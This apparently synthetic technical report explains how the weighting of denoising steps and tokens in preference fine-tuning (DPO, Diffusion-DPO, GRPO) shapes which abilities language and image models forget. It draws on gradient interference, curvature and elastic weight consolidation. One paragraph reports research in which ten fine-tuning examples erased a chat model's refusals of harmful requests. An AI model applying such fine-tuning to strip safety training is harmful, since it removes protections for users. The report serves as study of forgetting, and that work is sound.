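# How the weighting of training steps decides what preference fine-tuning makes a model forget

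## What are training steps, and what can fine-tuning erase?

Preference fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained generative model towards outputs that people, or a reward model built from their judgements, rate higher. Developers use it to make chatbots more helpful and image generators more pleasing. It changes the parameters that hold what the model learned earlier, so it can unintentionally damage other abilities. For example, a chatbot may get worse at arithmetic, or an image generator may start producing near copies of one picture. Both kinds of model build an output in many small steps, and their training loss is a sum over those steps. This report is about how the weight of each step in that sum affects what the model forgets.

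### Image generators and noise levels

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In training, a program mixes random noise into a clean image and the network estimates what the noise was. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made the approach popular, used 1,000 steps and a single network for all of them, with the step number as an extra input. Because the steps share parameters, an update that improves the model at one noise level also changes it at the others.

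Papers number these steps in opposite directions. It is easier to speak of the noise fraction *s*, which runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. Many recent image generators use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the noisy image is a straight-line mixture:

$$z_s = (1-s)\,y + s\,\varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $z_s$ is the mixture. The network learns to predict the velocity $\varepsilon - y$, which points from image to noise. Generation goes from noise to image. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) gives the usual procedure, which starts at *s* = 1 and repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the predicted velocity until *s* = 0.

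A network could just as well predict the clean image or the noise, since either one, together with $z_s$, determines the other. The choice looks like a matter of convenience, but it sets the step weights. Gagneux, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Flow Matching*, rewrite all three versions as one loss on the model's estimate $\hat{y}$ of the clean image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,y,\,\varepsilon}\left[\,w(s)\,\lVert \hat{y}(z_s, s) - y \rVert^2\,\right]$$

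Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random noise levels, images and noise, and $w(s)$ is the step weight. An error in the velocity becomes an error $s$ times as large in the clean image, so squared error on the velocity equals squared error on the image times $1/s^2$. The same algebra gives the weight for noise prediction.

| What the training loss compares | Implied weight $w(s)$ | at *s* = 0.1 | at *s* = 0.5 | at *s* = 0.9 |
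|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Velocity | $1/s^2$ | 100 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Noise | $(1-s)^2/s^2$ | 81 | 1 | 0.01 |

A developer who trains on plain squared error in the noise has therefore put thousands of times more weight on nearly clean images than on nearly pure noise, perhaps without thinking about weights. The weight also depends on how often training draws each noise level, so drawing one level twice as often doubles its weight. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (2023) shows exactly how this works for the common diffusion losses, which are all the same weighted loss with different weighting functions.

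Ho and colleagues inherited their step weights from theory. Their loss, a bound on the likelihood of the data, had a separate coefficient for each step. They dropped the coefficients, and the resulting "simple" loss gave less weight to steps with small amounts of noise than the bound did. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, a measure of how far generated images lie from real ones, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17. The model's fit to the data, measured by likelihood, got slightly worse, from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension, but the lost accuracy was in detail that, by their analysis, is mostly imperceptible.

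In theory, a model with unlimited capacity and unlimited training reaches the same optimum under any positive weighting, because it can get every noise level right. In *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn*, Klinger, Urfin and colleagues (2026) start from that fact and examine what happens when training stops early. In their analysis of data with two clusters of unequal size, training at low noise alone taught the model where the clusters lie, but not how common each one is. Fine-tuning runs are short, which is one reason to expect the weighting to matter there as well.

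### Language models and token positions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one, and the choice joins the text on which the next prediction depends. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

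$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_k \mid x,\, y_{<k})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $y_k$ is the token at position *k*, $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before it and $|y|$ is the length of the answer. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, both minimise the negative of such a sum. Every token has a weight of one by default, but developers change these weights, often without calling it weighting. Leaving the prompt out of the loss gives its tokens a weight of zero, and dividing by the length of the answer gives each token in a long answer less influence than each token in a short one.

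### Learning from pairs

Preference fine-tuning needs only a comparison between two answers, whereas SFT needs an example to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) contrasts two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run, then some rest. An annotator who picks the warmer reply creates a training example consisting of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$. The two replies give much the same advice, so the pair carries information about tone but none about arithmetic or French grammar, and nothing in it protects those skills from being forgotten.

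The procedure is the same for images. For example, an annotator might see two pictures generated from a prompt for a lighthouse in a storm and prefer the one with the more dramatic sky. Pick-a-Pic v2, a widely used collection of such choices, has about 900,000 training pairs for some 58,000 prompts, according to Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) reports that the pictures came from two image generators. Annotators therefore never compared a generated picture with a photograph.

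The classical way to use these comparisons has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a score $r(x, y)$, such that the output people preferred tends to score higher. They then train the generative model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left[\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

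In this objective, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$; $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts; and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty.

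Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the penalty with keeping the model where the reward model is accurate and with preserving the diversity of its outputs. How much diversity it preserves can be read off the exact solution, which they also give:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

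where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting. An output whose reward is higher than another's by 0.1 becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as before, and with a reward advantage of 0.5 the factor is about 148. Some narrowing is thus part of the optimum, even when the training goes exactly to plan, and the penalty only limits it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula above for $r$, put the result into a standard model of human choice (the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one output depends on the difference between the two rewards), and found that $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs:

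$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer, which is the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus the logarithm of its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The average now runs over preference pairs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the warm reply by 3 and lowers that of the blunt reply by 2, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss drops to about 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it would drop by the same amount if the log-probability of the warm reply had fallen by 5 and that of the blunt reply by 10. In that case,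 the probability lost by both answers would go to other text.

For an image generator the probability of a finished picture is too costly to compute, because it depends on the whole path from noise. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation for images, therefore compares denoising errors at a random noise level. As Kang and colleagues write it, in the notation used here,

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, T\, \lambda(s)\,\big[\rho_s(y_w) - \rho_s(y_l)\big]\Big)\right]$$

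where $T$ is the number of steps and $\rho_s(y)$ is the amount by which the model in training beats the reference model at estimating the noise in image $y$ at level *s*. The step weight is $\lambda(s)$. Earlier methods had treated it as a constant, Kang and colleagues found. It sits inside the logistic function, so doubling it does not simply double the update.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) goes back to explicit rewards. For each prompt, the model generates a group of outputs, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each output then receives an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, usually with a KL penalty. In a language model, every token gets the whole output's advantage, whether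 or not that token affected the score.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers studied how new training damages old abilities long before there were chatbots. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small neural network the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, and then the 17 that involve a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of practice on the twos. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of those sums right. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one also forget, but gradually. Researchers suspected that the network forgot because it stores everything it learns in a single set of weights, which is also what lets it generalise.

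Today's models start with far more knowledge and seldom lose all of it. The usual complaint about preference fine-tuning is the alignment tax, a smaller loss of general ability that accompanies training for human preferences. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, measured it on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. DPO on a full dataset of harmlessness preferences lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 76.86 to 71.44. The same data lowered the average of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, from 81.52 to 80.03. Training Llama on a random 5% of the pairs lowered its average by about one point. The tax evidently depends on the model and the amount of training as well as the method.

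### Suppression and removal

In this field, forgetting means only a measured drop in score. The ability may have been removed, so that the information is gone from the weights, or suppressed, so that the model shows it less often but it can still be recovered. You can't tell which happened from the lower score alone. The difference matters a good deal for safety, because a model that has merely stopped giving dangerous instructions may start again.

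The usual way to test whether a model has lost an ability is to retrain it briefly and measure how quickly the ability returns. Hetherington and Seidenberg used this test on early networks, which often relearned "forgotten" material very quickly, but French adds that later work found cases where networks had lost more of what they had learned.

The cleanest modern version comes from Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100%, and still reached 96% when they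 retrained after the new training had finished. The model couldn't have worked out one person's birthday from other people's, so the answers must still have been in the weights.

Their safety experiment is more striking but less conclusive. Ten training examples that recast Llama-2-7B-Chat as an obedient agent lowered its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals raised it back to about 99%. But refusing is a simple, general habit, and a model might learn it from ten examples even if it had never had it before. Training a model that had never had safety training on the same ten refusals would test this.

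Measured forgetting also depends on when the model is tested. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's recall of old facts while it trained only on new ones. When the new answers resembled those of only one part of the old material, recall of the other part collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift of all the old internal representations in one common direction, which disrupts recall but keeps the facts distinct from one another. They trace the slow decline to small changes in the representations of individual facts, which accumulate and do not reverse. Testing during the collapse would therefore have shown a severe loss of recall, even though later tests would have shown a modest one.

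### How researchers measure the losses

Forgetting in language models can be measured with general benchmarks, such as those in Kim and colleagues' suite, by subtracting the fine-tuned model's average score from the reference model's. The reference model in that study had already been through instruction training, so the difference doesn't include anything lost in the stages before preference fine-tuning.

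Studies of image generators rely on reward scores, which are ratings of the pictures by automatic judges of human preference. These scores mainly measure what the model gained from training, and they vary from judge to judge. When Kang and colleagues compared ordinary Diffusion-DPO with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, the fine-tuned model won 80% of the time according to PickScore, which rates overall preference, but 64% according to a model that rates aesthetics. A reward score for single pictures also can't measure whether a hundred pictures have become alike.

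That takes a measure of output diversity, which compares many outputs for the same prompt. The simplest is the average distance between pairs of outputs, after a separate network has turned each one into a list of numbers that stands for its content. For text, researchers also count distinct words and phrases, or compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations are plausible. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different items in a set. It starts from a table of similarities between all *n* items, where each item has similarity 1 to itself, divides the table by *n*, takes its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and computes

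$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The diversity score is 1 for four identical pictures, 2 for two pairs of duplicates, and 4 for four pictures with nothing in common. All such measures miss whatever their underlying similarity measure misses. Random garbage also scores high on most of them, so a diversity score means little without a quality score.

Evaluations usually measure safety by the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declines everything would score 100%, so careful evaluations also measure how often a model declines harmless requests.

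Researchers at a 1993 workshop asked whether catastrophic forgetting could be predicted. French, in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, reported that it was worst where the internal representations of different items overlapped heavily and the error on the new material was large. Preference fine-tuning raises two related questions. The first is whether the step weights determine which abilities a model loses, so that weighting the same preference data differently would preserve some abilities and lose others. The second is whether developers can predict a loss, such as a loss of variety or safe behaviour, before they train the model and measure it.

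## How does the weight on one step change what the model forgets?

Because all steps share parameters, fine-tuning at one step also affects tasks that never appear in the fine-tuning data. The step weights determine how strongly each step influences those parameters.

### Interference between gradients

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Write $g_b$ for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at step *b*, $w_b$ for the weight of that step and $\eta$ for the learning rate. One update of plain gradient descent changes the parameters by

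$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_b w_b\, g_b$$

Now take an old ability, such as arithmetic. Let $L_{\mathrm{old}}$ be the model's loss on arithmetic problems and $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ the gradient of that loss. If the update is small, the loss changes by the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters:

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}} \approx -\eta \sum_b w_b\,\big(g_{\mathrm{old}} \cdot g_b\big)$$

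An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Here it is positive when training at step *b* also helps with arithmetic, and negative when it hurts. *Timestep Weighting* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for how training at some noise levels affects the loss at another. The same algebra applies to any loss that depends on the shared parameters.

For example, suppose two steps have inner products of −0.4 and +0.1, and the learning rate is 0.01. With a weight of 1 on each step, the arithmetic loss changes by −0.01 × (−0.4 + 0.1) = +0.003, so the model gets slightly worse. With weights of 0.2 and 1.8, the change is −0.01 × (−0.08 + 0.18) = −0.001, so the model gets slightly better. The training data, the learning rate and the total weight are the same in both cases.

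Weights can change what the model forgets only if the gradients of different steps point in different directions. If all the gradients were parallel, new weights would only make the update longer or shorter, and if every inner product were negative, no positive weights could stop the loss from rising. When Ma and colleagues successfully fine-tuned a small image generator, the gradients of different noise levels agreed only weakly. The weights could therefore matter, although noisy gradients would also make the agreement look weak.

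Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the formula on individual questions. They trained a language model on the benchmark questions it had answered incorrectly, then checked which of its correct answers it lost. Among questions with a negative inner product, they compared the most negative third to the third closest to zero. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B lost 36% of the most negative third and 0.9% of the third closest to zero. Most of their other comparisons, across five models and four benchmarks, showed the same pattern. An exception was Llama-3.2-3B on medical questions, where the losses were 12.6% and 11.1%. These experiments all trained models on new knowledge, not on preferences.

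They also split the inner product into each parameter's contribution and found that roughly half to three quarters of the parameters contributed negatively. When they froze those parameters and trained only the rest, the models learned at least as many new answers as before and forgot almost none of the old ones. However, this method needs the gradients of the questions it protects.

The formula is reliable only for small parameter changes. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) made small changes to language models' parameters and measured the effect on individual facts later in the fine-tuning run. A linear model built from these measurements predicted the effects of further small changes with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a parameter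 change about 18 times as large as the largest one on which they had checked the linear model. Adam, the optimiser most developers use, rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. With Adam, the effects stopped being proportional to the changes after about ten steps.

### Curvature near a pretrained optimum

Pretraining lowers the average loss over a huge range of text or images until the gradient of that average is close to zero. The formula above therefore gives almost no change in the average loss, whatever the step weights. The gradients for individual abilities can still be large and cancel in the average, so the formula can work for individual questions.

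To see how the total changes, one has to add the next term of the expansion:

$$\Delta L_{\mathrm{old}} \approx g_{\mathrm{old}} \cdot \Delta\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the old loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* that forgetting near a pretrained optimum depends on the squared distance the model moves and on the curvature in that direction. Moving twice as far in the same direction causes four times as much forgetting.

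Putting the weighted update into the quadratic term gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2 \sum_b \sum_c w_b\, w_c\; g_b^{\top} H\, g_c$$

The weights now enter as products, so each step's own curvature term $g_b^{\top} H g_b$ is multiplied by the square of its weight. Suppose two steps have curvature terms of 10 and 2, and the cross terms are zero. Weights of 1 and 1 give a sum of 12, and weights of 0.2 and 1.8 give 6.9. But if both curvature terms were 2, the same uneven weights would raise the sum from 4 to 6.6. Concentrating the weight on a few steps therefore itself adds to forgetting, unless those steps move the model in directions where the old loss is flat.

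Watts and colleagues checked the quadratic approximation on language models with 60 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on computer code. It usually overestimated the rise in pretraining loss. It was accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates and became a loose upper bound at higher ones. They also reduced the curvature by pretraining with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they are slightly disturbed. When the models had learned code equally well, pretraining loss had risen by about 0.1 with this method and 0.5 without it. In a model with a billion parameters, the method reduced forgetting on three of four datasets, but not on the fourth, a music dataset. Step weights can influence whether an update follows the steep or flat directions of a pretrained model's loss, though they can't flatten the loss itself. These experiments covered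 only SFT and compression, so it is an open question whether curvature explains forgetting equally well in preference fine-tuning.

### Fisher information and elastic weight consolidation

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, far too many to store for a large model. Researchers often replace it with Fisher information, and usually keep just one number per parameter:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

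$F_i$ is large when a small change in parameter *i* would greatly change the probabilities of the model's own outputs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, chose it because it matches the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives and never implies negative curvature. Many programs use the empirical Fisher, a shortcut that takes the outputs $y$ from the training data instead of from the model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns against equating the empirical Fisher with the Hessian away from a minimum.

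Kirkpatrick and colleagues used Fisher information in a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{new}}(\theta) + \frac{c}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the parameter's value after the old task, and $c$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls parameters back toward their old values, and pulls harder on the important ones. If one parameter has a Fisher information of 100 and another has 1, moving the first by 0.01 adds as much to the penalty as moving the second by 0.1.

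In one test of EWC, a network learned to read handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled in one fixed way, then in another. Plain training on the new shuffle destroyed performance on the old one. Penalizing changes to all parameters equally protected much of the old task but kept the network from learning the new one properly. EWC preserved the old task while letting the network learn the new one. In a harder test, one network learned ten Atari games in turn, and human-level play on a game scored 1. The total score stayed below 1 without EWC, but the network learned to play several games with it.

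EWC has had mixed results on language models. Yang, Zhan and colleagues used it as a baseline when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions the model had got wrong. EWC cut the share of correct answers that the model lost from 46.5% to 36.8% on medical questions and from 19.8% to 8.5% on commonsense questions. It made little difference on general knowledge, and on school science questions the share lost rose from 9.3% to 17.2%. One weakness of EWC is that it uses a single number per parameter, so it ignores parameters that matter in combination. For image generators, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes an approximation that includes such combinations along one shared direction, with almost no extra overhead.

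EWC puts weights on parameters, but its penalty can also guide the weights on steps. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) uses the penalty's gradient, $F(\theta - \theta_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as a substitute for $g_{\mathrm{old}}$ when the old training data are unavailable. It scores each token by combining an inner product, computed with this substitute, with how much the token helps with the new task, and leaves the lowest-scoring tokens out of the loss. The substitute is zero before training starts, so it becomes informative only once the model has moved. It can then show whether a token would push the model further in directions that the penalty weights heavily or bring it back.

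### Weights hidden in the prediction target

Because the prediction target sets an image generator's step weights, changing the target reweights the steps. For a network that predicts velocity, an error in the velocity is $s$ times as large in the implied clean image and $1-s$ times as large in the implied noise. Squaring these factors gives the weights relative to an unweighted velocity loss:

| What the training loss compares | Weight on the velocity loss | at *s* = 0.9 | at *s* = 0.1 |
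|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | $s^2$ | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Velocity | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Noise | $(1-s)^2$ | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Comparing clean images gives a nearly pure-noise input 81 times the weight of a nearly clean one, and comparing noise does the reverse. Switching from one comparison to the other therefore changes the ratio of these two weights by a factor of more than 6,500.

The weights depend on what the loss compares, which can differ from what the network outputs. For example, a network that outputs a clean image can train on velocity errors after a simple conversion. *Beyond the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) lists all nine combinations of output and loss. Networks with different outputs can learn differently even with the same weights.

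Ma and colleagues found three related reinforcement learning methods that each used a different target: noise, velocity or the clean image. Developers often just keep the target from pretraining. Gagneux and colleagues give a statistical case for weighting low noise heavily in pretraining. A slightly noisy image leaves little doubt about the clean one, and maximum likelihood gives more weight to more certain observations. But that argument is about fitting a fixed dataset, so it doesn't follow that the same weights are good for moving a model towards higher rewards, let alone for protecting its other abilities.

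### Sampling and scale

Sampling can stand in for explicit weights. Let $q(s)$ be the probability of drawing level *s*, $w(s)$ its explicit weight and $\ell(s)$ its average loss. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[\,w(s)\,\ell(s)\,\right] = Z\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q_w}\left[\,\ell(s)\,\right], \qquad q_w(s) = \frac{q(s)\,w(s)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average weight. For example, giving two equally common levels weights of 0.2 and 1.8 has the same expected result as leaving them unweighted and drawing them 10% and 90% of the time.

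The noise schedule assigns a noise level to each step number, so it can unintentionally change how often training samples each level. If a program picks step numbers uniformly, it will sample high noise often when the schedule has many high-noise steps. Without a correction, changing the schedule therefore changes the weights on the noise levels. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) describes a loss that corrects for how densely the schedule covers each level. With this correction, a new schedule changes the variance of the loss estimates but does not change the expected loss.

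Sampling and explicit weighting give the same estimate on average, but their individual estimates can differ a lot. In the example with weights of 0.2 and 1.8, if both levels have a loss of 1, explicit weighting gives either 0.2 or 1.8, while sampling always gives 1. If the loss at the level with the small weight is 9, explicit weighting always gives 1.8, while sampling gives either 9 or 1. Ma and colleagues compared the methods in 27 matched pairs of runs for each of two rewards. With a reward based on the edges in an image, sampling did better in 23 pairs and tied in four. With a reward based on red cars, it did better in 13, worse in nine and tied in five.

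In preference fine-tuning, weighting a step more heavily and drawing it more often can differ even in their average effect, because the loss is not a plain sum. Diffusion-DPO puts its step weight $\lambda(s)$ inside the logistic function, so the pull of a pair is proportional to $\lambda(s)\,\sigma(-m)$. The margin $m$ measures how much the model already favours the preferred image, and it is also proportional to $\lambda(s)$. At the start $m$ is zero, and doubling the weight doubles the pull. Once $m$ reaches 1, doubling the weight slightly lowers the pull, from 0.27 to 0.24. Drawing the noise level twice as often doubles its expected pull in both cases.

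Anyone comparing weightings also has to separate a profile's shape, meaning the relative weights of the steps, from its overall scale. With plain gradient descent, changing the weights from 1 and 1 to 2 and 2 is the same as doubling the learning rate. A weighting that trains the model less will make it forget less, and can look protective for that reason alone. Giving every profile the same total weight doesn't solve the problem, because typical losses differ between noise levels.

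Ma and colleagues therefore scaled each profile so that, before training, the weighted losses had the same root-mean-square size on a fixed set of 512 examples. They then trained with seven shapes at five scales. For four of the six rewards, the same shape did best at every scale, but for the other two the best shape depended on the scale. They were comparing rewards, but a comparison of forgetting should also match the models on how much they have learned, as Watts and colleagues did.

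### Why unlikely tokens pull hardest

For a language model, the loss at one position is $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the target token. The network computes a score $z_j$, called a logit, for every token *j* in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The loss is therefore

$$\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$$

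The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j$, and $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the target and nothing for the other tokens. Hence

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = p_j - e_j$$

where $e_j$ is 1 for the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a vocabulary has three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the target is the likeliest token, gradient descent pushes the three logits in proportion to +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. If the target is the least likely token, the pushes are −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9. The push on the target's own logit is always $1 - p_y$, so a token that the model already expects hardly pulls at all.

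*Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low probability can mean either that the model lacks something the example teaches or that it favors a good alternative. SFT pushes the model toward the example equally hard in both cases, and in the second it can overwrite useful knowledge.

*Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) shows that GRPO has the same gradient, multiplied by a number that depends on the answer's advantage. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, the size of a token's gradient at every layer lies between two multiples of $1 - p_y$. They also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and updated only the tokens with a probability below 0.25. The probabilities of the likely tokens still changed, and by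 more than when they updated only tokens with a probability above 0.75. Leaving a token out of the loss therefore does not keep its probability from changing.

### One factor for every token in a pair

The DPO gradient, which Rafailov and colleagues derived, has a single coefficient for each pair of answers:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{pair}} = -\,\omega\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \omega = \beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_l) - \beta\,h(y_w)\big)$$

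The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so every token in the preferred answer has a weight of $\omega$ and every token in the rejected answer has a weight of $-\omega$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.038 when the gap between the log-ratios reaches 5, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly lose influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the factor could make the model degenerate.

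But DPO applies the same factor to every token in both answers, whatever the token contributed to the annotator's choice. If the rejected answer is rude but its arithmetic is correct, DPO pushes down the probability of the arithmetic along with that of the rude wording. The only exceptions are tokens in an opening that both answers share word for word. Because these tokens have the same context in both answers, their gradients are identical and cancel.

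### What token weights cannot do

A developer can multiply each token's loss by a further weight. Li and colleagues proved that, in SFT, a weight of zero or more never reverses the token's direct pull, which either raises the target's logit and lowers the others or does nothing. For example, a weight of 0.5 turns the pushes of −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9 into −0.35, −0.1 and +0.45. The same reasoning applies to DPO, with the sign reversed for rejected answers. A weight of zero would stop DPO from directly pushing down the correct arithmetic in the rude reply, but only a negative weight would reinforce it.

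The proof covers only the token's own logits. Because tokens share parameters, the rest of the batch can still move a token's probability the other way. GRPO is meant to raise the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage, but Yang, Luo and colleagues found that slightly fewer than half of such tokens with a probability already above 0.75 rose after an update. The limit also doesn't apply to an old ability's total loss. In the two-step arithmetic example, changing two positive weights turned a loss into a gain.

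To reverse something a model learned from SFT, Li and colleagues first finish the training, then freeze the change in the parameters and multiply its effect by adjustable factors, which can be negative.

### Weights on the reward and weights on the KL penalty

A "low weight" on a step is ambiguous because the weight may apply to the reward signal or to the KL penalty. Lowering the reward's weight at a step reduces drift from the reference model there, while lowering the penalty's weight allows more drift.

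In GRPO the two add up to one coefficient for each token. Without the clipping that limits large updates, and for answers fresh from the current model, the expression that Yang, Luo and colleagues give reduces to

$$A + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the two probabilities are those of the token under the reference model and the current model. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a token whose probability has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4. The penalty contributes 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.05, a mild pull back down. If the probability has instead dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, the penalty contributes 0.1 × (10 − 1) = +0.9, which almost cancels an advantage of −1.

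The downward pull on a token never exceeds $\beta$, however far the token's probability has risen. The upward pull can be very large when the probability has fallen close to zero, but GRPO applies it only when the model generates that token, which by then is rare.

Multiplying a step's reward and penalty by the same factor changes how fast the model learns at that step, but not the balance between the two, which in the ideal case determines where training ends. Halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 does change the balance, and raises the boost that a reward advantage of 0.1 gives an output from a factor of 2.7 to 7.4. Ma and colleagues note that weights on noise levels do not change the ideal endpoint as long as the reward, the reference model and $\beta$ stay the same.

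DPO has no separate penalty to weight. Its $\beta$ both scales the update at the start and makes $\omega$ shrink sooner as the model moves away from the reference. In Diffusion-DPO, the step weight $\lambda(s)$ multiplies $\beta$, so a larger step weight makes the early updates at that noise level stronger, but a smaller departure from the reference model is then enough to fit the same preferences.

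## Which image features depend on which noise levels?

The layout and main content of a generated picture take shape at high noise, and fine detail appears at lower noise. This order is well established, but the boundary between the two stages is blurred and shifts with the model and the reward. A developer who puts the training weight on low noise to change a model's textures may therefore also affect how it composes a scene.

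### Coarse to fine

Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes, because photographs vary strongly over large areas and only weakly from one pixel to the next, whereas random noise is equally strong at every scale. A little noise hides the texture of a house's brick wall, but it takes much more to hide the outline of the house. A network that receives a very noisy image therefore has only coarse information to work with.

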